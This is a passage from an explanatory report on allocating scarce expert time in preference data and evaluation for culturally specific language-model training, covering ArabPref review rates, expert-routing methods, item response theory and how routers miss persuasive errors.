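Countries varied widely around that average. The reviewers rejected none of Egypt's 329 pairs but 112 of Somalia's 144 and 86 of Djibouti's 137. The list of websites has eight sources for Egypt and none specifically for Somalia or Djibouti, so Gemini may have had little material on those two countries. But the list has none for Oman or Bahrain either, and reviewers rejected only one pair from each. Either the drafts for Oman and Bahrain were much better, or their reviewers were less strict.

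Second reviewers checked a tenth of the data and agreed with the first reviewers on 90.1 per cent of the preference pairs. Since reviewers accepted most pairs, much of this agreement could have come from chance. If the second reviewers also rejected about 15 per cent, the two groups would agree on 74 per cent of pairs by chance, and kappa would be about 0.62. That is respectable, but it is an average over all countries, so it can't show whether the Egyptian reviewers approved pairs too easily.

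The reviewers did not check the 15,530 English pairs used for training. If each country's training pairs contain errors at the same rate as the pairs they did check, about 2,200 are wrong, including some 380 of the 488 for Somalia. Most of what a model learned from them about Somali customs would then be false.

Even so, training directly on ArabPref's pairs improved two small models. The table shows their results before and after training. GPT-4o scored the cultural appropriateness of their written answers from 1 to 5, and a separate multiple-choice quiz tested whether they could recognise local norms.

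| Model and language | Written answers, before | Written answers, after | Quiz, before | Quiz, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais, English | 3.41 | 4.33 | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| Jais, Arabic | 3.40 | 4.24 | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, English | 3.41 | 4.26 | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, Arabic | 3.89 | 4.01 | 57.6% | 58.0% |

The written answers improved far more than the quiz results, and the Arabic quiz gains are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o graded the written answers, and its scores correlated fairly well with native speakers' scores in a sample of 100 (rank correlation about 0.7). But it graded them against reference answers that presumably came from the same Gemini drafts as the training pairs. The models may therefore have learned Gemini's way of giving polite advice as well as some facts about Arab customs.

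A smaller experiment suggests that a team could also check its training data if it trained on fewer pairs. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen on only 30 pairs per country, or 660 for all 22. Its English score for cultural appropriateness rose from 3.41 to 4.02, about 70 per cent of the gain from the full collection, but its Arabic score did not improve. If each pair took one reviewer five minutes, checking 660 pairs would take 55 hours, while checking all 15,530 would take almost 1,300.

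### What is lost when experts can only accept or reject?

A reviewer who can only accept or reject drafts can remove false customs but can't add missing ones. After the review, Somalia had 32 English test pairs left, the fewest of any country. The Somali reviewers evidently knew much that Gemini didn't, but they mostly deleted pairs. They would never see a draft about a custom that no travel blog mentions, and advice for visitors is unlikely to cover how families divide an estate.

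Partly correct drafts are also a problem when reviewers can only approve or reject them. One ArabPref norm states that married couples in Tunisia may hold hands in urban areas. If Gemini had left out "in urban areas", the reviewer would have had to either approve a claim that is wrong for villages or reject one that is right for Tunis. For the grandfather question, if a Maliki scholar rejected a draft that gave the grandfather everything, the developer would avoid a bad example but still lack a good one.

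People also tend to follow the suggestions they are shown. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), on French historical documents, cites research in which seeing a model's label made raters more confident but no faster, and drew them towards that label. The paper's own system shows people two conflicting outputs, so they have no single suggestion to defer to. This would help with the grandfather question if one output mentioned the brothers and the other didn't, but not if both left them out.

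*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using experts' time in a study of mathematics tutoring. Two education researchers wrote a guide for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories, and six language models used it to label 6,595 remarks. These two experts then helped improve the guide in three ways, all focused on remarks the models had disagreed on. The table shows how often the models' labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other remarks with each version of the guide.

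| What the experts did | Time per expert | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the first guide | not recorded | 53.4% |
| Edited rules that a model had drafted | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Labelled 60 disputed remarks each and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Revised the guide themselves over six months | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

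Editing drafts brought almost no improvement. A model wrote the drafts without information about how the experts would decide borderline cases, and the experts seem to have left many of its guesses unchanged. They spent much less time on editing than on the other tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Explaining disputed cases worked best and took the least mental effort, which the experts rated at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5 for editing and 7 for answering questions.

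A new team probably wouldn't get such a gain from 2.8 hours. These experts had already spent six months on the project, and their explanations drew on that practice. They also explained the cases after finishing the other two tasks, and they had written the test labels themselves. Because the study covered only two people and one subject, the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern that explaining a difficult case can improve how a model handles many similar ones. In inheritance law, a scholar might write that an answer "leaves out the schools that let the brothers share", and a model could turn that into a rule for every question about a grandfather.

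Experts' past judgments can also serve as examples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models compare new pairs of answers using the instructions that human raters used and up to eight examples retrieved from a trusted collection. If an expert has judged a similar inheritance case, the model can follow that judgment, but if the closest example is about wedding gifts, it has to rely on its own knowledge again.

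### Sending only some comparisons to experts

Most comparisons in ordinary preference data don't need a scholar, so a developer could save the scholars' time by sending them only the ones that do. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave an early formal statement of the difficulty. In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the number that multiplies the score gap, $\beta$, depends on both the rater and the comparison:

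$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i(A,B)\,[\,r(A)-r(B)\,]\big)$$

A jurist might choose reliably on inheritance (a high $\beta$) but less reliably on tax (a low $\beta$). The expertise problem is to choose comparisons and raters well when nobody knows these values.

Tests of the method used two simulations, a pole balancing on a cart and a walking figure, with four computer programs as specialised raters. When raters were chosen at random, the trained systems averaged 396 on the cart and 259 on the walking figure. When every comparison went to the most expert of the four, the scores rose to 756 and 890. The cart results varied a lot between runs, but the gain for the walking figure was far too large to be due to chance.

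These tests used each rater's true $\beta$, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge can't be known for people. They also note that some comparisons fall outside every rater's expertise. A question about how French tax applies to an estate divided under Maliki law might be too hard for both the jurist and the tax lawyer, and sending it to the better of the two wouldn't help much.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater one $\beta$ per subject and choose the comparison and the rater together. Their method looks for the combination that would narrow down the reward model's scores the most. For a given pair of answers, the information in one choice is proportional to

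$$\beta^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers the first answer. A higher $\beta$ makes a rater's choice more informative, but a choice that anyone could have predicted adds almost nothing.

Suppose an expert has a $\beta$ of 2 and a general rater has a $\beta$ of 0.5. The expert's choice carries about seven times as much information when the true score gap between two answers is 1, but the general rater's carries about 20 times as much when the gap is 4. At the larger gap, the expert will almost certainly choose the better answer, which shows only that the gap is large. The general rater's occasional mistakes help to show how large it is. Under this formula, even a developer with unlimited expert time should leave obvious comparisons to general raters.

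Liu and colleagues tested the method on real ratings from the PRISM data, with participants sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons chosen by the method picked the better answer to 90.6 per cent of the easier general questions from an outside test, compared with 79.0 per cent for a model trained on randomly chosen comparisons. On Python programming problems, the figures were 58.0 and 53.4 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

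The method needs an estimate of each group's $\beta$ on each topic. The researchers took theirs from the existing PRISM ratings, but a new project has no such ratings. Like agreement coefficients, the estimates also make experts who disagree with a mistaken majority look unreliable.

More seriously, $\beta$ can't fall below zero in this model, so it can't describe the general raters in the inheritance example, who prefer the wrong answer more often than not. A router built on the formula would treat their ratings as weak evidence for the right answer when they are evidence for the wrong one.

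Systems already in use often route items between models and people. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one for online shopping data. The system accepts a model's quick answer on easy items, asks the model to reason longer when that is likely to help, and sends people the items the model would probably get wrong either way, up to a fixed budget for human review. It treats the human verdict as the truth, which may be reasonable for shop listings with written rules, but for a disputed inheritance the developer would still have to decide which people should judge the answer.

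### Choosing the questions that reveal most

A developer can also save time by dropping questions that don't help to tell good models from bad ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how useful each question is. In a common version, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information a question gives about a model is $a^2P(1-P)$. A question that the model has an even chance of answering correctly is about five times as informative as one with the same $a$ that it answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI's filter for IndQA was a cruder way to drop questions that most models could already answer.

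Marivate recommends the method for languages with few qualified raters, because a small set of well-chosen questions can replace thousands of uneven ones. But experts first have to grade many models' answers to estimate $a$ and $b$, which is hardest to do in these same languages. Trying out 300 questions on 20 models would mean grading 6,000 answers, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each.

The method can also discard the wrong questions. Suppose that most questions in a test concern Hanafi law and a few concern Maliki law. Models that do well on the Hanafi questions may do no better than others on the Maliki ones, so the Maliki questions would get a low $a$ and look uninformative. A developer who dropped them would remove the minority subject from the test. Estimating the numbers separately for each school would avoid this, but it would require grading more answers.

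Active learning applies a similar idea to training data. After each batch of ratings, a program picks the next comparisons based on where the reward model's predictions are still uncertain. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with 20 raters and 1,000 comparisons, random selection gave an average error of 3.30 in the reward model's numbers. Choosing only the comparisons reduced the error to 1.48, a larger improvement than choosing only the raters, which reduced it to 2.16. Choosing both reduced it to 1.25.

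That result may not carry over to cultural questions, because the simulated raters had no tendency to prefer wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that comparisons with a nearly certain result contribute little, so an active learning program will tend to skip them. If the reward model has become certain that fluent answers are better, the program will skip the pairs that could correct it.

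### What 200 expert hours can buy

Suppose a developer has 200 hours of expert time for questions about Islamic family law. If three experts judge each comparison and each takes five minutes, a comparison takes 15 minutes of expert time, and 200 hours is enough for 800 comparisons. If an expert can write a rubric for one question in an hour, the same time is enough for 200 rubrics. A model could write 50 answers to each question, and the rubrics would cover all 10,000 answers, or a million if training required that many. But they would still cover only 200 questions, or 133 if a second expert spent half an hour reviewing each rubric.

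Routing makes expert time cover more questions by sending experts only the comparisons that need them. Suppose the developer has 10,000 comparisons and 8 per cent of them need expertise. A perfect router would send those 800 to the experts, who could judge exactly that many in the 200 hours budgeted, and the other 9,200 to general raters. The experts' hours would then in effect cover the whole set.

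A real router will miss some comparisons that need expertise. The table assumes that the experts' majority is always right and that general raters choose the wrong answer in 60 per cent of these comparisons, as in the earlier example.

| How the developer picks comparisons for experts | Comparisons needing expertise that reach experts | Left to general raters | Wrong labels among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
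| 800 at random | 64 | 736 | about 442 |
| Router that finds half | 400 | 400 | about 240 |
| Router that finds all | 800 | 0 | 0 |

False alarms can do as much harm as misses. If a router flagged all 800 comparisons that need an expert and another 800 that don't, the budget would cover only half of those flagged, and about 400 of the comparisons that need an expert would again go to general raters.

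The harm depends on which comparisons the router misses. If it misses them at random, each type of error still reaches the experts about half the time. The correct answer then wins in all the expert labels and 40 per cent of the others, or 70 per cent overall, and the reward model would score it about 0.85 higher than the flawed one. If the router instead catches every wrong fraction but never an answer that leaves out a school of law, it still finds half of the errors, but general raters would label every comparison with a missing school. The correct answer would win only 40 per cent of those comparisons, and the reward model would score it about 0.41 lower.

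If a router flags only the 400 comparisons it finds, reviewing them would take 100 of the 200 expert hours. The team could spend the other 100 on a random sample of the comparisons the router didn't flag. At five minutes each, with one expert per comparison, the experts could review 1,200 of the remaining 9,600 and should find about 50 that needed an expert. The team could then estimate that the router had missed roughly 300 to 500 in total. The experts' notes on those 50 would also show whether the misses had something in common.

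### Why routers overlook errors that general raters don't notice

Most routers send experts the answers that show signs of doubt, such as disagreement among raters or low model confidence, so they miss errors that nobody notices.

Suppose three general raters judge each pair and the router sends every split vote to an expert. If each rater prefers the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the three will disagree on 72 per cent of such pairs, and the router will catch most of the errors. If the error is more persuasive and each rater prefers the wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, they will disagree on only 27 per cent. The router therefore misses the most convincing errors most often. Pairs that differ only in style may divide raters evenly, in which case the three will disagree 75 per cent of the time. Experts could then spend much of their time judging style instead of the subject they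 know, such as inheritance law.

A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to which answers people need to check. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a cheap labelling model called Jev on 18 tasks to see whether people could skip the labels it was most confident about. On the median task, 38 per cent of items had a confidence of at least 0.9, and 82 per cent of those labels were right, below the researchers' minimum of 85 per cent. On a task about empathy, Jev was this confident about 78 per cent of items but right about only 38 per cent of them, barely above the task's base rate of 37 per cent. A developer who sent people only the doubtful items on that task would have kept hundreds of wrong labels for every thousand items.

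Disagreement between several models is a better signal. He and colleagues found that the models' labels were less accurate where they disagreed. Disagreement between models from different companies was also more useful than disagreement between the answers of one model told to imitate different experts. But companies train their models on much of the same text. If most of the text about a grandfather's inheritance has him inheriting everything, all six models will agree, and the router will send nothing to the scholar.

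Routing questions by subject avoids some of this, because nobody has to notice an error. The developer could send every question about inheritance to an expert, however sure the raters are. Experts would then review more answers that turn out to be fine, and someone who knows the culture has to draw up the list of subjects. Routing by subject would also miss questions that don't mention a custom, like the one about when to open a farewell present in a German office.

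A team can test any of these routers before relying on it by mixing in pairs with planted errors and counting how many reach the experts. The team should first show these pairs to a few general raters, then report the router's results separately for errors that most raters noticed and errors that most missed. If the two kinds were equally common, a router that caught 90 per cent of the first and 10 per cent of the second would catch half of all the errors, but it would add little to what the general raters could already see.
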